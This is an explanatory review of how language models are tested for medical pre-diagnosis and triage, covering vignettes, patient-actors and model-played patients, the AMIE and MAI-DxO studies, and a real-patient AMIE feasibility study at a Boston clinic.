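# Language models in pre-diagnosis and triage: what tests with simulated patients can and cannot show

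## Pre-diagnosis, triage and the kinds of simulated patient

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write fluently from very large amounts of text. Because these models can hold a conversation, developers and hospitals have proposed using them for pre-diagnosis and triage, before the patient sees a doctor, nurse or other clinician. Pre-diagnosis means taking a history, by asking about the symptoms and their background, and listing the conditions that could explain them. Triage means deciding how urgently the patient needs care and where. Much of the evidence that models can do either task comes from tests with simulated patients, in which an actor, a written case or another language model stands in for a real patient.

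### A headache, from first question to disposition

In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) describe a case that they present as representative and that shows both jobs at once. A 41-year-old woman tells an online triage tool for the general public that she has had a headache since yesterday. She says little, and does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life, or that it came on as she lifted a suitcase.

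A clinician taking her history would ask how the pain began, how fast it grew, and whether she has a fever, a stiff neck or a weak arm. A headache that peaks within seconds is a red flag, a symptom or fact that points to a dangerous condition and calls for urgent care. It can be caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain and can be fatal.

The history is used to draw up the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain her symptoms. Tension headache and migraine are common, so they reasonably top the list if the history omits the sudden onset. Once the sudden onset is known, haemorrhage has to be ruled out, even if a harmless cause remains more likely. Triage then ends in a disposition, the course of action, which can range from self-care to an ambulance. In her case, it should be going to hospital that day.

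In the case Sivanathan and colleagues describe, the tool suggests tension headache and migraine, and mentions haemorrhage only when prompted. It advises against a lumbar puncture (drawing spinal fluid through a needle, which can reveal blood) and assigns the patient to routine follow-up. It never asks how the pain began, though it misreads nothing she types. The case also shows that a tool can include haemorrhage among the possible diagnoses and still make the wrong triage decision.

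### Two errors of unequal cost

Sending the woman to routine follow-up is under-triage, which means assigning less urgency than the case needs. Over-triage means assigning more urgency than the case needs, such as sending an ambulance for a migraine. A missed haemorrhage can be fatal, while a needless scan costs money, takes an afternoon and exposes the patient to some radiation. Sivanathan and colleagues say the consequences differ by orders of magnitude.

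Let *p* be the chance that a patient has an emergency, *M* the loss from missing it and *F* the loss from a false alarm. The expected loss is *p* × *M* if the patient stays at home and (1 − *p*) × *F* if she goes to hospital, so hospital is the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Hospital can therefore be the right disposition even when migraine is the most likely diagnosis, and a system that is excellent at naming the most likely condition can be dangerous at triage.

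Over-triage also does harm, because mild cases far outnumber emergencies and every needless referral lengthens the wait for people who are seriously ill. A system that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage, but it would be useless. A test therefore has to count the two errors separately, because a single accuracy figure gives them equal weight.

### Who decides

How much harm an error can do depends on who acts on the model's output. Four arrangements are possible.

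| Arrangement | What the model does for the woman with the headache | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for the clinician | Questions her before the visit and writes up her answers | The clinician |
| Advice to the clinician | Also suggests possible diagnoses and a level of urgency | The clinician, perhaps swayed by the suggestion |
| Advice to the patient | Tells her what the cause might be and where to go | The patient |
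| Decision with no clinician | Books routine follow-up or sends her to hospital | The system |

In *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence*, Graham, Auger and colleagues favour starting near the top of the table, with a model that interviews people on a waiting list and summarises their answers so that the clinic can arrange investigations before the appointment. They expect oversight to loosen in three phases as evidence builds up. The clinician is at first "in the loop", approving each output, then "on the loop", watching and stepping in where necessary, and eventually, perhaps, "off the loop". When they wrote in 2026, one product based on a language model had approval to give clinicians diagnostic support, and none had approval to take histories interactively and diagnose.

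Advice to the patient does not fit this scheme well. The patient makes the decision herself, but she has no medical training and cannot notice when the tool fails to ask about something she does not know is important.

The public already uses this arrangement. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a company figure of more than 300 million people a week who ask the chatbot health questions. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) said that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so, or roughly 200 million, though the two figures may not cover the same questions.

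Independent surveys give smaller but more useful numbers, because they ask people what they want from AI. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found in May that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 25% had used a chatbot to work out what was causing symptoms (pre-diagnosis) and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor (triage). Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in American panel and found that health was the largest of 28 subjects, the main topic of 10.2% of conversations, though people who volunteer their chats may not be typical.

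The British figures are the most relevant to the question of harm. King's Health Partners (2026), a London health partnership, and two partner organisations surveyed 2,093 UK adults in March and found that 15% had used a chatbot instead of contacting a GP or another National Health Service provider. Among those who had sought health advice from AI, 21% had decided against professional care because of something the chatbot told them. Some of them were surely right to do so, but the survey cannot show how many were wrong.

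### The argument for letting a model ask first

The case for these systems is usually made in pieces. Set out in full, it runs roughly as follows.

1. There are too few clinicians for the patients who need them.
2. Taking histories uses up much of the time that clinicians have.
3. Language models know enough medicine to list the likely and the dangerous conditions and to judge urgency.
4. Language models can draw out of a patient the facts that this knowledge needs.
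5. When a model errs, somebody catches the error before it does harm.

Therefore patients gain when a model questions them first.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about health systems, which tests with simulated patients cannot support or refute. Graham and colleagues defend both by pointing to a worldwide shortage of health workers and to primary care consultations of 10 to 15 minutes, where a model could talk with a patient for hours, with breaks whenever the patient wants. Their figure of one neurologist per 91,175 people in the UK dates from a 2018–19 survey, but the general point is hard to dispute. Premise 2 also assumes that the clinician trusts the model's summary, since asking the patient everything again would cancel out the time saved.

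Premise 3 is the best supported, and tests with simulated patients address it directly. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, accepts that models diagnose a broad range of conditions accurately when they receive a structured, curated summary. Sivanathan and colleagues accept this too, but they dispute premise 4. They argue that a model's basic training teaches it to continue a text with probable words and its later training teaches it to please, but neither teaches it to look for what the patient left out.

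That argument has a weakness, because a training objective does not determine how the finished model behaves, and developers can train a model to ask questions. OpenAI, for example, reports that its recent models have become better at asking for relevant context and at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Premise 4 therefore needs to be tested, usually with simulated patients who can answer questions.

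Whether premise 5 holds depends on the arrangement. Researchers can show clinicians a model's mistakes on simulated cases and count how many they catch, but clinicians may catch fewer at the end of a long clinic. Where the model advises the patient alone, there may be nobody to catch them. The conclusion needs evidence of how real patients fare compared with how they would have fared without the model. Actors playing patients can't provide this evidence because the model's advice doesn't affect their health.

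### Vignettes, patient-actors and model-played patients

Testers accept that limit for good reasons. They write the case, so they know the right answer. They can run the same case again on another system. And a model can repeatedly send home a simulated patient with a haemorrhage without hurting anyone.

A vignette is a short written description of a case, which a model or a person then judges. The tester controls every word of it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a study in which three physicians settled the correct urgency of 60 such cases, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. Vignettes cost little, and a tester can change one detail, such as the patient's insurance, and see whether the advice changes. But they leave out the questioning. Someone writing up a headache, for example, must choose whether to include the words "peaked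 within seconds", and a writer who includes them has done the hardest part of taking the history for the model. A vignette can therefore support premise 3 but gives very little evidence about premise 4.

Patient-actors are trained people who play patients from a script, so a test that uses them includes a conversation. The practice comes from medical teaching. In the early 1960s the neurologist Howard Barrows began training people at the University of Southern California to act out illnesses, so that he could examine every student on the same patient. In 1975 Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee described the objective structured clinical examination, in which students pass through a series of timed stations, many with an actor, and examiners mark them against a fixed checklist. Medical schools still often use "simulated patient" to mean only the actor.

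With an actor, the tester controls the facts in the script and, less firmly, how they are performed. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) calls actors highly realistic but slow and costly to recruit, train and maintain. An actor playing the woman with the headache has also read that the sudden onset matters, which the real woman does not know. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that an actor reciting a case cannot stand in for someone who does not know what to mention. A good script can tell the actor to hold the detail back until asked, but it is harder to script someone who misunderstands the question or has persuaded herself that the headache is only stress.

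A model-played patient is a language model instructed to act as the patient in a conversation. It is cheap enough to run thousands of times, and the tester controls nearly everything about the patient, including temperament. *VeriSim* (2026) varies how noisily its patients communicate. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) starts from real general-practice records and makes some patients vague or disoriented. Two senior physicians checked a sample of 32 of its conversations and judged 93.8% of the patients' turns plausible for a real patient.

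The tester also sets the case mix, meaning the proportions of mild, serious, typical and unusual cases. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), 25% of cases are mild, 45% moderate and 30% severe. This mix is sensible for finding failures, but family doctors see a different one, so a model's average score on it does not show how well the model would do in a clinic.

Patients played by language models also have odd habits. Clinicians reviewing *PatientAgentBench* noticed patients using phrases such as "crisis level symptoms". In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), two physicians found that some patients disclosed a symptom abruptly and late, and that others offered their own differential diagnosis. A patient who suggests that the pain may come from an earlier blood clot does part of the diagnosis that the system is being tested on. A test can also use language models for every role. In *MedPI* (2026) they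 act as the patients, the doctors and the judges, which the paper states as a limitation.

### Three ways for a simulated patient to be valid

"Realistic" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Face validity is whether clinicians find simulated patients hard to tell from real ones. Models do well on it. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026) built 44 patients with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants picked out the model's replies less often than they would have by guessing. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes, with some scepticism, that researchers sometimes offer such results as evidence that a simulation is valid.

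Distributional validity is whether simulated patients show the same range and frequency of conditions and behaviour as real ones. It is a property of the group, so it can't be seen in a single transcript, and *PSI-Bench* (2026) notes that the usual average scores for simulated depression patients do not measure it. *The Average Patient* (2026) measured it by having 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and comparing them with real respondents who had the same total score. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, at moderately severe and severe totals, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of items and the models to at most 4.5%. Each model played a typical depressed person, with nearly every symptom at a middling level.

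In the same study, human imitators came closer to real patients than the models did. Students told to fake an injury for money answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals; for the models, the ratio was at most 0.37. The group of fakers was small (39 people) and none was a trained patient-actor, but the gap is wide. Giving the model a real patient's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. These results all concern psychiatric symptoms. If they carry over to headaches or chest pain, a triage system tested on model-played patients would seldom encounter people who lack the textbook symptoms, whom triage easily misses.

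Predictive validity is whether scores with simulated patients predict results with real ones. It matters most when deciding whether to use a system, and in principle it does not depend on the other two. Vignette scores could rank systems correctly even though a vignette looks nothing like a patient. Finding out requires running the same test on real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports such a comparison outside medicine, with 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, and the systems under test succeeded more often with them than with the real people. The size of the gap may well differ in a clinic. But the woman with the headache is uncooperative in this way, and a simulator that is too forthcoming would tell the model about the suitcase.

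## The strongest results with simulated patients: AMIE and MAI-DxO

Google and Microsoft have each built a system that diagnosed simulated patients more accurately than doctors did. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) chatted with patient-actors in a study published in *Nature* in April 2025. Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) worked through written cases that reveal their facts only on request, in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Both systems had to ask for the facts that an ordinary vignette gives at the start. The results therefore bear on whether models can get the necessary facts from a patient (premise 4), as well as whether they know enough medicine (premise 3).

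### How AMIE learned to take a history

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) started from PaLM 2, a general language model from Google. They trained it further on medical exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and transcripts from a collection of 98,919 in-person visits in the United States. But real visits cover too few conditions, and transcribed speech is full of slang, interruptions and sentences that make sense only to the people in the room.

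So they had AMIE practise on itself, a method known as self-play. Each round went as follows.

1. AMIE searched the web for the typical patients, symptoms and treatments of a disease, and wrote a vignette of one patient who had it.
2. One copy of AMIE played the patient and another played the doctor, while a third decided when the conversation was over.
3. A fourth copy, which had the true diagnosis, criticised the doctor's performance.
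4. The doctor began again with the same patient, using the criticism and its record of the earlier attempt. It did this twice.
5. The researchers added the improved conversations to the training data, trained a new version of AMIE and started the next round.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. Self-play works well for games such as Go, where the rules determine who won. A consultation has no such clear result, so Tu and colleagues used the diagnosis instead. They knew which disease each vignette described and could automatically discard conversations in which AMIE failed to identify it.

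A critic that knows the diagnosis can point out the question the doctor should have asked. This partly answers Sivanathan and colleagues, who argue that nothing in a model's training teaches it to look for what the patient left out. The patients were undemanding, though. They were told to answer truthfully, and every conversation had to end with a differential diagnosis and a plan. Tu and colleagues concede that this requirement is unrealistic for some conditions and that the patients did not cover the full range of real backgrounds, personalities and motives.

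In use, AMIE produces each reply in three steps. First, it summarises what the patient has said, drafts a differential diagnosis, notes what information is missing, and assesses its own confidence and the urgency of the case. It then writes a reply with further questions or, if necessary, advice to go to an emergency room. Finally, it revises the reply, checking for factual errors, needless repetition and lack of empathy. With the woman whose headache peaked within seconds, AMIE should note in the first step that the speed of onset is unknown, and ask about it in the second.

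### The test with patient-actors

Tu and colleagues modelled their test on the objective structured clinical examination. They used 159 scenarios (75 from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the UK). They recruited 20 patient-actors and 20 primary care physicians, half of each group from India and half from Canada. The physicians had a median of seven years' experience after specialist training.

An actor played each scenario twice by live text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each chat lasted at most 20 minutes. AMIE and the physician then each submitted a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses and a plan, including whether the patient needed to be seen in person or by video. Three specialists in the relevant field, from a pool of 33, rated both consultations without being told who had conducted them.

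The main measure was top-*k* accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* listed. AMIE did significantly better than the physicians for every *k* from one to ten. Tu and colleagues plot the size of the lead but give no percentages in their text. The comparison is fair up to *k* = 3, because every physician named at least three conditions. Beyond that it favours AMIE, which always named ten, while the physicians named about five on average.

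The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 axes, and the patient-actors did so on 25 of 26. An axis is one item on a rating form, such as how complete the differential diagnosis was or whether the doctor showed empathy. These counts are less impressive than they sound because most of the axes concern communication and empathy, so a system that writes warm, full replies can score higher on many of them at once. AMIE's replies were also much longer and more clearly structured than the physicians', and Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have made AMIE seem to spend more time on the patient.

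The axis most relevant to triage is how appropriate the advice was on escalation, that is, on whether the patient should move from the chat to a video or in-person consultation. The specialists found no significant difference here between AMIE and the experienced physicians, which is a respectable result for AMIE. They also found none in confabulation, which covers statements that are false or have no basis in the conversation. AMIE's lead in diagnosis did not extend to triage, and top-*k* accuracy does not measure whether a correct list of diagnoses is followed by the right plan.

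### Asking and interpreting

To find out why AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the physicians, Tu and colleagues had it draw up diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. These lists were about as accurate as the ones AMIE made after its own consultations, and more accurate than the physicians' lists from the same conversations. The researchers conclude that AMIE was about as good as the physicians at obtaining information and better at interpreting it.

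So the model's lead over doctors is evidence for premise 3. On premise 4, the model matched the doctors, who were working in an unfamiliar medium.

Parity may also reflect how easy these patients were to question. When Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose from only the start of each conversation, the first ten turns were enough for an accurate differential, whoever had asked the questions. If the important facts come out that early, a test can't easily distinguish an excellent interviewer from an adequate one. The patient-actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners with experience of such examinations, so they probably knew what each question was meant to find out.

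In a separate experiment with patients played by a language model, AMIE coped with many different personalities, but its diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had low English literacy.

### Why text chat, and which patients

Text chat was a sensible choice because most people already use language models that way, it could reach large numbers of patients, and it put AMIE and the physicians under the same conditions. But physicians usually take a history in person, by telephone or by video, and mostly use text for things like repeat prescriptions and test results. Those in the study had two practice consultations and no formal training in the format, whereas AMIE had been built for it. They also couldn't see or hear the patient, which can tell a doctor a good deal. Tu and colleagues warn that the study does not represent usual practice, even in telemedicine. A fair reading is that AMIE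 did better than physicians in the kind of consultation it was built for, which matters if patients are going to consult by chat anyway.

The case mix is a more serious limit. The earlier preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), had 149 scenarios, nearly all with a disease to find. The *Nature* version adds ten about patients with no new worrying diagnosis, such as someone whose constipation has already cleared up. With three similar cases among the other 149, that makes about 13 of 159, or 8%. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing patients in primary care mostly involves ruling disease out. AMIE seemed to keep its lead on the ten added cases, but ten are too few for statistical significance. The scenarios also left out children and psychiatric illness.

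The design shows that AMIE can question a cooperative, scripted adult by text about as well as a primary care physician can, and can make a better differential diagnosis from the answers. It does not show how AMIE would do with people who have no script to answer from, or how often it would alarm people who are well. Google's researchers have since extended the method to follow-up care in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, with 21 physicians and 100 scenarios that run over several visits. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a later version interviewed real patients before their appointments.

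### MAI-DxO and the case that answers questions

Microsoft's researchers were concerned that tests that give a model a finished summary and a choice of answers hide faults, including settling on a diagnosis too early and ordering medical tests indiscriminately. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary", as Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*.

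Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 consecutive diagnostic puzzles, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025, into interactive cases. Their paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, is the preprint of the *Science* study. A physician or an AI system first sees only two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

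A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file. It gives out a finding only in response to a specific question or a named test, declines vague requests and does not interpret results. If the woman with the headache were one of these cases, the gatekeeper would decline a request for "blood work", but if asked how fast the pain came on, it would answer that it took a few seconds.

Many questions are about things the published case doesn't mention. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but this revealed to participants that the line of inquiry was a dead end. The researchers had it invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, real and invented, and after discussion found none that revealed the diagnosis.

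A second model scores the final diagnosis from one to five by comparing it with the published diagnosis. A score of four or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would then be largely the same. Physicians who scored a sample mostly agreed with the model, and when they disagreed, they usually thought its scores were too strict.

The benchmark also totals the cost of each workup. Questions and physical examination cost a flat $300 per visit, and each test costs what a large American health system charged for it in 2023. Cost is a rough proxy for the other burdens of testing, such as delay and invasiveness. Because several questions in a row cost no more than one, the pricing gives systems a good reason to ask questions before ordering tests.

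MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to poor-value tests, and a fifth checks the work for consistency. The panel then agrees on the next step.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel, using the same model, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted to swallowing it, and a test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795. The case illustrates why questioning matters, but also how readily the gatekeeper discloses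 information that a real patient might well have denied.

### The scores against physicians

The preprint compared several versions of the system with 21 American and British generalists, who had a median of 12 years' experience.

| Who made the diagnosis (2025 preprint) | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheapest of the three listed | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
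| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked on only the 56 most recent cases and the systems on all 304, but the systems did at least as well on those 56 as on the full set. With o3, the panel mainly made diagnosis cheaper, since o3 was nearly as accurate without it. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel.

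An obvious objection to the physicians' score of 19.9% was that they had not been allowed to look anything up. Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the original cases are online, and they listed it as a limitation. In the *Science* study, physicians could use textbooks and the internet, according to Lapid. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that they still scored far below MAI-DxO on the very hard cases, 36% against 83%. Reference materials probably account for much of the physicians' improvement over 19.9%, though the two studies may differ in other ways.

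The gap is between the system and generalists, however. In practice such cases go to specialists or whole teams, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), notes that the study did not include specialists. Nori and colleagues had already asked whether the proper comparison is an individual doctor or a hospital team. For a patient who cannot see a specialist, the generalist is the right comparison, and a score of 83% is impressive. The same report attributes much of the system's progress to better underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best.

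### Hard cases, emergency cases and healthy people

The journal chooses difficult and instructive cases. None of the patients in the preprint's set was healthy or had something harmless, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that was not there. They also did not know whether its advantage would hold for everyday conditions.

The *Science* study partly answers whether MAI-DxO's advantage carries over to more typical cases, using a second set from the records of an American emergency department. On these cases MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Its lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33, mostly because the physicians did better. Two sets of cases are not enough to establish a trend, but the lead may well keep shrinking as cases become more ordinary and doctors have less room for improvement.

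Even the emergency cases may differ greatly from the patients who use a triage system. On the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe them as closer in form to discharge summaries, the reports hospitals write when a patient leaves. Patients written up this way have usually been fully investigated, whereas someone typing a complaint into a chat window at home has not, and often has nothing seriously wrong.

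MAI-DxO's best scores are also a poor match for pre-diagnosis because they depend on blood tests, scans and biopsies, which a system that questions patients before the appointment doesn't have. Nori and colleagues tested a version that could ask questions but not order tests, and that version is much closer to pre-diagnosis than the ones that made headlines.

MAI-DxO's conversation partner is also less like a patient than AMIE's actors were. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language and never misunderstands a question or forgets anything. Nori and colleagues call it an "oracle" and deliberately did not measure bedside manner. The study therefore shows that MAI-DxO can choose informative questions and tests, in a sensible order and at a reasonable cost, when every well-formed request gets an accurate answer. It does not show how MAI-DxO would cope with a vague, frightened or mistaken person.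 It also does not measure the harm a wrong diagnosis would cause, because a missed emergency and a missed rare disease that could have waited a month each count as one incorrect diagnosis.

Microsoft's researchers plan to test triage directly in the emergency waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Some patients there can safely go home and others can't, so a study could count under-triage and over-triage separately.

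## AMIE with real patients in a Boston clinic

Google has tested AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, though not in the emergency department. Between April and November 2025, people with an urgent care appointment at Healthcare Associates, the hospital's primary care practice, chatted with AMIE before they saw a clinician. These appointments are for problems that should not wait for a routine visit but are not emergencies. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) presented the results in March, and *The Lancet* published the study in October.

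The preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, reports that 100 people finished a chat. The *Lancet* version counts only the 98 who also went to their appointment, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Of the other two, one had recovered before the appointment, and the other was outside Massachusetts on the day of her remote appointment, and state law did not allow her to have it from there. Both saw their doctors later and came to no harm. The preprint had already excluded them from its accuracy figures, so those figures are the same in the *Lancet*.

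### How the clinic version works

The clinic version had no special medical training, unlike the version that chatted with the patient-actors. The researchers used written instructions to steer Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer general-purpose Google model. Like the earlier version, it keeps a working differential diagnosis and a list of information gaps. These notes and a draft management plan, which it updates as it goes, guide it through five phases.

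1. AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. It takes the history. It has no fixed questionnaire, and picks each question to suit the diagnoses it is considering and the gaps on its list.
3. It asks further questions to separate the remaining diagnoses, then summarises what the patient has told it and invites corrections.
4. It presents possible diagnoses and next steps, worded as things to discuss with the clinician.
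5. It checks that the patient has understood, answers questions and sometimes revises its assessment, until the patient ends the chat.

The summary in phase 3 lets patients correct misunderstandings, but it doesn't protect against omissions. The woman with the headache would find nothing wrong with a summary that left out how the pain began, so only the list of gaps could lead AMIE to ask her about it.

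The team refined the instructions using feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with patients played by a model. Developers can find and fix faults this way even if scores from the practice conversations don't predict results with real patients, as long as a test with real patients follows.

After 50 chats, AMIE's replies became slow because the research servers lacked computing power. The team switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model from the same family, and expected little loss of quality. The results therefore combine data from two versions of the system.

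### Who took part

Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, and each patient had booked an appointment about a single main complaint. Patients had to be adults who already belonged to the practice, spoke English as their main language and had an account on its online portal. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer, not just a phone, because the supervising doctor watched through a shared screen. The researchers excluded patients known to be pregnant, because of restrictions from the hospital's ethics board, and people with mental health complaints, because nobody had tested AMIE on psychiatric problems.

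The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 114 started a chat and 100 finished one. Seven dropped out because of technical trouble on their side or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. The researchers had to exclude the other two because one wanted to discuss something related to pregnancy and the other mental health, although their charts listed different reasons for the visit. Scripted patients always present the complaint they were assigned, so this mismatch does not arise with them.

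The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, while more than half of all urgent care visits in the period were by people over 60. About 55% said they were extremely confident about filling in medical forms on their own. The supervising doctors noticed that older patients often needed much longer, partly because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. The participants were therefore probably easier for AMIE to question than the clinic's average patient.

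### A doctor watching every chat

Each patient chatted with AMIE from home, up to five days before the appointment. One of seven internal medicine physicians watched the whole conversation on a video call, out of the patient's sight. The doctor had instructions to stop the chat for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- serious distress caused by the conversation;
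- a potential for clinical harm, in the doctor's judgement;
- a request from the patient to stop.

When the chat ended, the same doctor spoke to the patient, dealt with any worries and corrected any errors. The first ten patients formed a pilot. The team then paused recruitment, reviewed the transcripts and decided the protocol needed no changes.

Before the visit, the clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary. This clinician was never the supervising doctor. The documents included AMIE's possible diagnoses but not its management plan, which the researchers kept for their own comparison. So AMIE advised both the patient and the clinician, with the supervising doctor present to catch mistakes before either could act on them.

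### No stops, but several corrections

No supervisor stopped a chat. Supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that, in the *Lancet* paper, one chat contained a made-up statement and a doctor added clinical information in five others.

The researchers described three such cases in the preprint. In one, the supervisor asked more about the patient's symptoms and ruled out a condition that might have needed emergency care. In another, the supervisor specified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third was a correction to the date of a past operation, which AMIE had placed in the future.

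Asking about red flags and telling patients when to go to hospital are central to triage, so it matters that a doctor thought AMIE's conversation needed supplementing on both. Neither case counted as a safety stop. A supervisor who will speak to the patient a few minutes later has little reason to interrupt the chat. Zero stops therefore means that no chat went so badly that a doctor felt unable to wait for the end. That is a good result for a first trial, but it doesn't show that AMIE made no unsafe omissions, and about a hundred chats are too few to rule out rare failures.

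The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, and the researchers point out that this may have changed how they behaved. People who are being watched may be less likely, for example, to argue with a chatbot using information they found online, and such information can make a model's answers less safe.

A clinician later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and the patient became anxious. A long differential diagnosis is useful to a clinician, who can discount the unlikely entries, but a patient reading it at home may worry about it for up to five days. A stop criterion for severe distress during the chat would not cover worry that develops afterwards.

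### How often AMIE listed the right diagnosis

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them compared it with AMIE's list of possible diagnoses and counted an exact or very close match as correct. AMIE's first suggestion was correct in 55 of 98 cases (56%), and one of its first three was correct in 73 (75%). The list included the correct diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), always within the first seven entries.

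Campbell (2026), in *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk*, writes that AMIE got the diagnosis right 90% of the time. This is too generous, because AMIE gave a list of up to seven conditions, which left much of the diagnosis to the clinician. The list is still useful for pre-diagnosis, and AMIE produced it from a text conversation, without an examination, tests or the patient's medical record.

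The figure may also be slightly too high because no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. Those diagnoses relied on a clinician's judgement, sometimes about a complaint that went away without treatment. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before the visit, so AMIE may have influenced the answers that the researchers marked it against. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these cases than in the 46 that a test confirmed, but the difference was not significant, and illnesses that need no test are probably easier to diagnose. Accuracy remained high in the confirmed cases, so this influence cannot explain most of the result.

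The researchers looked at how AMIE's working diagnosis changed during each conversation. When AMIE ended with the right diagnosis, its list of possible diagnoses was already much more accurate after the first exchange, and further questions improved it. When AMIE ended with the wrong one, further questions did not help. Its stated confidence rose in both kinds of conversation and did not predict whether it was right. The researchers compare this to premature closure, doctors' habit of settling on a diagnosis too early. Passing patients to a human when the model is unsure is a natural safety rule for triage, but it would miss many of the cases that need a human, at least with AMIE as tested here.

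### The comparison with clinicians

Eight physicians rated the diagnoses and management plans of AMIE and the clinicians without being told which was which, with three physicians rating each case. The researchers cut the two differential diagnoses for each case to the same length and had a language model put the plans into a standard format.

| What the physicians rated | Result | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
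| Quality of the differential diagnosis | No significant difference | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | No significant difference | 0.1 |
| Safety of the plan | No significant difference | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | Clinicians better | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | Clinicians better | 0.004 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AMIE and the clinicians were equally good. A high value does not prove they are equal, because 98 cases may be too few to detect a real difference.

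The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. The researchers suggest that AMIE's plans were less practical and less economical because, with less information, it had to consider more possible conditions and recommend more tests. AMIE might well close part of that gap if it had access to records.

The clinicians also had AMIE's transcript, so the study compared AMIE with clinicians who had often read its opinion. It can't show how either would have compared with clinicians working alone. Not all of the clinicians were fully trained doctors. Of the 100 scheduled visits, 62 were with senior physicians, 26 with residents (doctors still in specialist training, whose plans a senior physician oversees) and 12 with nurse practitioners.

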